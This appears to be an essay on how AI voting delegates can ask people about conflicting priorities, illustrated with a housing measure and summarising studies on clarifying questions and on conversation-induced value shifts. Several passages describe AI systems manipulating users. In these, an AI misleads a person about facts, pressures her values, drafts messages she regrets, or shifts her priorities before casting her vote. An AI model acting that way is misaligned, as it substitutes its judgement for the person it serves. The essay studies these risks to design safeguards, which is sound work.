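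The participants knew what they wanted because the photograph stayed in front of them throughout. The housing voter has no such reference when a delegate asks how many homes would make up for displacing 300 households. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that people who delegate a task often have uncertain or changing preferences, and that the results may not apply to them. Even so, the participants left out details they could see, and supplied them when asked. A voter might similarly forget to mention that her view of displacement depends on whether tenants can stay in the district.

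The reward would also need to change. An assistant that earns the same credit for asking about any missing detail has as much reason to ask about corner shops as about tenants, even if only the answer about tenants could change the vote. A developer could instead take people whose weights are known, hide some of the weights from the delegate, and reward it for voting as the full set implies. Such data is scarce because few people have ever given a complete set of weights.

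The assistant learned what to ask but not when to stop. When Pranav M R and colleagues let it decide for itself, it asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. A delegate therefore shouldn't rely on the model to decide when it has asked enough. Ordinary software can instead check whether every admissible set of weights now gives the same vote.

### From general questions to specific ones

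An AI can also learn the order in which to ask questions. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) started from profiles of film viewers that a language model had written from the viewers' ratings. One profile listed action and comedy, a taste for heroism and spectacle, three favourite directors, and limited interest in animated musicals.

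A larger model wrote a question for each piece of information in a profile, then removed the pieces one at a time, starting with the most specific, until the profile was empty. This produced a series of partial profiles, each paired with the question that would restore the next piece. The researchers trained a smaller model, Gemma 7B, on these pairs in reverse order. Starting from an empty profile, it learned to ask about genres before directors, a pattern the researchers call funnel questions. They report that training made the questions more effective and the reconstructed profiles more accurate. Another language model played the viewer, so the result shows that the questions can recover a written profile but doesn't show whether they suit a person.

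A funnel makes sense when the assistant knows nothing, since someone's favourite genre rules out most films. But a delegate facing the housing measure already has the voter's general statements, and they conflict. If it asks "How important are tenants to you?", she will probably repeat T in other words. Prothro and Grigg's interviews are another reason to start with the particular case, because many of the voters accepted a general principle but rejected its application.

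The simulated viewers answered "I don't know" whenever the profile had no relevant information, and Montazeralghaem and colleagues took this to mean that the viewer had no preference. A delegate can't assume that. The voter may say "I don't know" because she doesn't mind either way, because she wants to know where the tenants would go, or because both outcomes matter to her and she can't rank them. The delegate may treat the two outcomes as equally good only in the first case.

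### Priorities that shift during a conversation

A question can also change what it is meant to measure. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether talking to a language model shifts people's values even when the model makes no recommendation. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas each, one after another. One was whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city although their partner liked where they lived. Participants wrote advice for the person in each dilemma and then rated how well various descriptions of people's values matched their own.

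The groups' procedures differed only on the middle dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to promote any values, recommend an action or settle the matter. The instructions named no specific values. The other 50 read a fixed text that combined the three models' output and restated considerations already in the dilemma.

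Rahman and colleagues scored each person by subtracting social values, such as concern for others and respect for tradition, from personal ones, such as achievement and independence. All four groups began on the social side. After the conversations, the three groups that had used a model were on the personal side:

| Model | Shift relative to the fixed text, in points on the six-point rating scale | Effect size (d) | Difference from the fixed text after the next dilemma |
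|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 | between −0.06 and 0.08 for all three models |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 | |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 | |

The effect size d is the shift divided by the standard deviation of people's scores before the conversation. If the scores follow a normal curve, a shift of this size moves someone from the middle of the group to above 64 to 69 per cent of it. By the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

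Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. People's raw ratings of concern for others changed little. But a trade-off depends on the relative importance of the two sides, so raising one can be enough to reverse a vote. On the housing voter's original points, No wins by 110 to 100. Suppose she hopes to rent one of the new flats, and a conversation about the measure makes her think more about her own prospects, raising H to 115 points for a few minutes. A delegate that asks her then and votes immediately will vote yes. By the evening H is back at 100, and she no longer agrees with the vote.

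For most advice, a shift that fades so quickly does little harm, because the person can reconsider before acting. But if a delegate immediately turns her answer into a vote, she has no chance to reconsider.

Rahman and colleagues didn't measure votes or score which course of action people recommended, so the experiment doesn't show that the shift changed any decision. The participants were also advising strangers. Those who talked to a model spent about four minutes longer on that part of the study than those who read the text, so some of the effect may come from thinking for longer. Everyone in the middle phase saw something an AI had written, so the study can't rule out that the fixed text had an influence of its own.

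The later priorities may be no more people's own than the ones they gave just after the conversation. The conversation may have reminded them of considerations they had neglected, which they then forgot again when they turned to another problem. This possibility is a reason not to discard an answer just because it followed a conversation. But the three models moved people in nearly the same direction, and people can't confirm a change of mind they have never had a chance to look back on.

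Waiting is an easy safeguard. The last phase of the study took about six minutes, so even a short delay might be enough, although the shift may have faded more because participants considered a new dilemma than because time passed. If the voter spends the delay reading about the same measure, the shift could last longer. The delegate can ask on Monday, tell her how it plans to vote, and cast the vote on Wednesday unless she changes her answer. If the deadline is an hour away, it can at least keep the question short and leave any discussion until after she has answered.

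The voter's satisfaction with the delegate wouldn't reveal whether it had shifted her values. Participants rated the models on seven measures, including trust and the quality of the responses, but these ratings did not reliably predict whose values had shifted. Participants' written advice also resembled what their model had told them more than what the same model had told someone else about the same dilemma. If a delegate discusses the measure at length and then asks the voter for her reasons, she may repeat some of the delegate's reasons, which it would then record as hers.

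### Judgements that people hand over

Outside experiments, people often ask AI for more than help with thinking. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that don't fit their values.

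Their example is close to the housing case: a person has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely persuade her that the land is scrub. It might describe the forest accurately but pressure her into accepting that economic needs come first. Or it might leave her beliefs and values intact but, when she asks it to write a public comment, produce one that doesn't express her position. A delegate can fail the housing voter in the same three ways, by misreporting the forecast, talking her out of T, or casting a vote that doesn't match her answer.

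Sharma and colleagues use the term "value judgement distortion potential" for conversations in which a person leaves moral judgements to the AI, so that its values could replace the person's own. Severe cases, in which the person did this systematically, made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. The AI most often judged someone's character, and next most often told the user what to do. Nearly all of these users had asked for a verdict, and they rarely argued with it.

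The study found no conversation in which such a distortion had demonstrably occurred. This is only weakly reassuring, because the method could detect a distortion only if the person recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. The study did find cases involving actions, in about 18 of every 100,000 conversations. Typically, people sent a message that the AI had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A voter is less likely to discover a mistake, because a ballot cast on the wrong side of a close trade-off looks like any other and gets no reply, unlike a message to a partner.

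Handing a value-laden action to an AI is one of the warning signs in this study, so every AI delegate would count as having the potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues judge deference by whether the result matches the person's values, rather than treating it as harmful in itself. The person's approval may not reveal whether it does. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of positive ratings than average. A developer who trains a delegate on such ratings could inadvertently reward it for telling people what to think.

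### How often to ask

Consulting voters takes up their attention. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised this in a February 2026 proposal for personal voting agents. According to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*, he thinks a shortage of attention, rather than ideology, is the main weakness of democratic systems, including online organisations whose members vote on how to run them. He thinks AI could help if people use it carefully. But he calls the idea that "AI becomes the government" dystopian, because he thinks weak AI would govern badly and strong AI would maximise the risk of disaster.

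These two concerns conflict over how often an agent should consult the person it votes for. An agent that asks about every vote takes up the attention it was supposed to save, while one that never asks replaces human decisions with its own, a small instance of what Buterin warns against. An agent can respect both concerns by voting without a question when the person's statements support a verdict, and asking only when they leave a conflict unresolved.

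The burden depends on how long each question takes. Suppose a shareholder's delegate votes on 300 resolutions a year and finds 60 unresolved conflicts. At one minute each, the questions would take an hour a year. If each conflict took as long as a round with the trained image assistant, they would take more than seven hours, and most shareholders would give up well before the end. This is another reason to prefer one well-chosen question to an interview, and to apply each answer to more than one vote where possible.

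Asking too little can also leave a model open to other influences, because it doesn't know what the person wants. Pranav M R and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models chose between products with matching prices and ratings. Many of the models were easily swayed by nudges, but an explicit profile of the user suppressed the effect. A delegate that has no answer from the person about tenants may likewise be swayed by the wording of a leaflet supporting the measure.

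### The wording of a trade-off question

A useful question names the conflict, gives the amounts at stake, asks about this particular trade-off and makes "I don't know" an acceptable answer. For a voter who is willing to trade T against homes, and who has already put a value on local control, the delegate could write:

"Your principles conflict on this measure. Planners expect it to add 20,000 homes and to displace 300 tenant households, who would receive compensation. It would also let the state overrule local zoning. You told me that local control is worth about 8,000 homes to you, which leaves 12,000. Would you accept displacing 300 households to get 12,000 homes? You can answer yes, no or 'I don't know'. If you don't know, I'll abstain, as you asked."

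Naming the conflict lets her correct the delegate if it has misread the measure or her principles. She may reply that L was never about land beside a railway, in which case the delegate shouldn't subtract the 8,000 homes from the total. Stating the amounts keeps her from answering a question about how much tenants matter in general. Because the delegate tells her what happens if she doesn't know, she doesn't need to invent an exchange rate to avoid wasting her vote.

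The question is long, but the image study suggests that people will accept longer questions if there are fewer of them. It asks for a yes or a no because the vote is yes or no. The delegate can also add "Is there anything that would change your answer?" so that the person can reply in her own words. She might write that she would accept the measure if the tenants could stay in the district. A list of options would probably not have included that condition, and the delegate can check it against the text of the measure.

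Compare a leading version:

"Thousands of families are waiting for a home they can afford. Would you support this measure if the small number of tenants affected received fair compensation?"

This question is leading even if everything in it is true. It describes the families who would gain but reduces the tenants to "a small number". Whether 300 is small and whether the compensation is fair are part of what she has to decide. The question also leaves out zoning and gives her no way to say she isn't sure. A question can lead just as strongly the other way: "Should the state be able to evict 300 families and ignore your town's wishes?"

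A delegate may produce a mild version of either without being told to persuade. The models in the study by Rahman and colleagues were told not to take sides, but they chose which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each. A fixed template leaves less room for this, since the model only fills in the figures and the names of the principles. Developers could test the template on groups of people before using it, with half reading about the homes first and half reading about the tenants first. If the two halves answer differently, the order is affecting the vote, and the delegate should at least randomise it so that the errors don't all favour one side.

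Testing on the voter herself is harder because she still remembers the first version when she reads the next. But if she answered after a long discussion, the delegate can send her the plain question a day later. Two matching answers are better evidence than one. If the answers differ, the conflict stays unresolved until she chooses between them.

When she answers "I don't know", one more question is usually enough to find out why. If she wants more facts, the delegate can look them up. If she doesn't mind which way the vote goes, the delegate can vote either way with her permission. If she can't rank the outcomes, the delegate should follow the default she chose.

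### Using an answer again

Suppose the voter answers that she would accept displacing 300 compensated households for 12,000 homes. Her answer settles this measure. It may also settle others, but which ones depends on what the delegate assumes.

The delegate can decide some later proposals with almost no assumptions. Suppose another measure would displace 250 compensated households and add 15,000 homes, with no effect on zoning. It would displace fewer households and add more homes than the trade she accepted, so the delegate can vote yes, provided nothing else about the measure bears on her principles. If she had answered no, the delegate could use the same reasoning to reject a measure that displaces 400 households for 10,000 homes.

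For other proposals, the delegate has to scale the person's answer up or down. A measure that displaces 150 households and adds 9,000 homes offers 60 homes per displaced household, more than the 40 she accepted. If each household counts equally, she should vote yes, but if the first 150 evictions cause most of the harm, 9,000 homes might not be enough. The delegate can use her answer here only if it tells her that it is assuming each household counts equally.

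Her answer doesn't extend to a different kind of trade, such as a measure that offers no compensation or one where most of the displaced tenants are over 80. An answer of "I don't know" doesn't extend to other trades either, so the delegate shouldn't store it as evidence that she is indifferent. She may have a firm view when the numbers are different.

The delegate has to save the question along with the answer. Montazeralghaem and colleagues found that keeping both in a profile improved their model's performance and helped it avoid repeating itself. The question's wording also determines what a voter agreed to. If her file contains only "accepts displacement for housing", the delegate could apply her answer to a plan that displaces 3,000 households without compensation. The record should include the amounts, the conditions, the date and whether she had just discussed the subject with an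 AI.

That last item matters more for a stored answer than for a single vote. If a conversation briefly made her own prospects more important to her, an immediate vote applies the error to one measure, while a saved answer can apply it to every housing measure for years after her priorities have returned to what they were. Before using an answer a second time, the delegate should therefore ask her to confirm it once on another day, without a discussion first.

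Even a confirmed answer can mislead. When Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices to settle new conflicts, the result contradicted the person's own preference in 15 per cent of the cases where she had one. A delegate that reuses answers will make similar mistakes, and the voter can catch them only if she hears about the vote while she can still change it. A short notice is enough:

"I plan to vote yes on the Eastside measure. It would displace 250 households, with compensation, and add 15,000 homes. In October you said you would accept displacing 300 households for 12,000 homes. Could you tell me by Friday if you see this one differently?"
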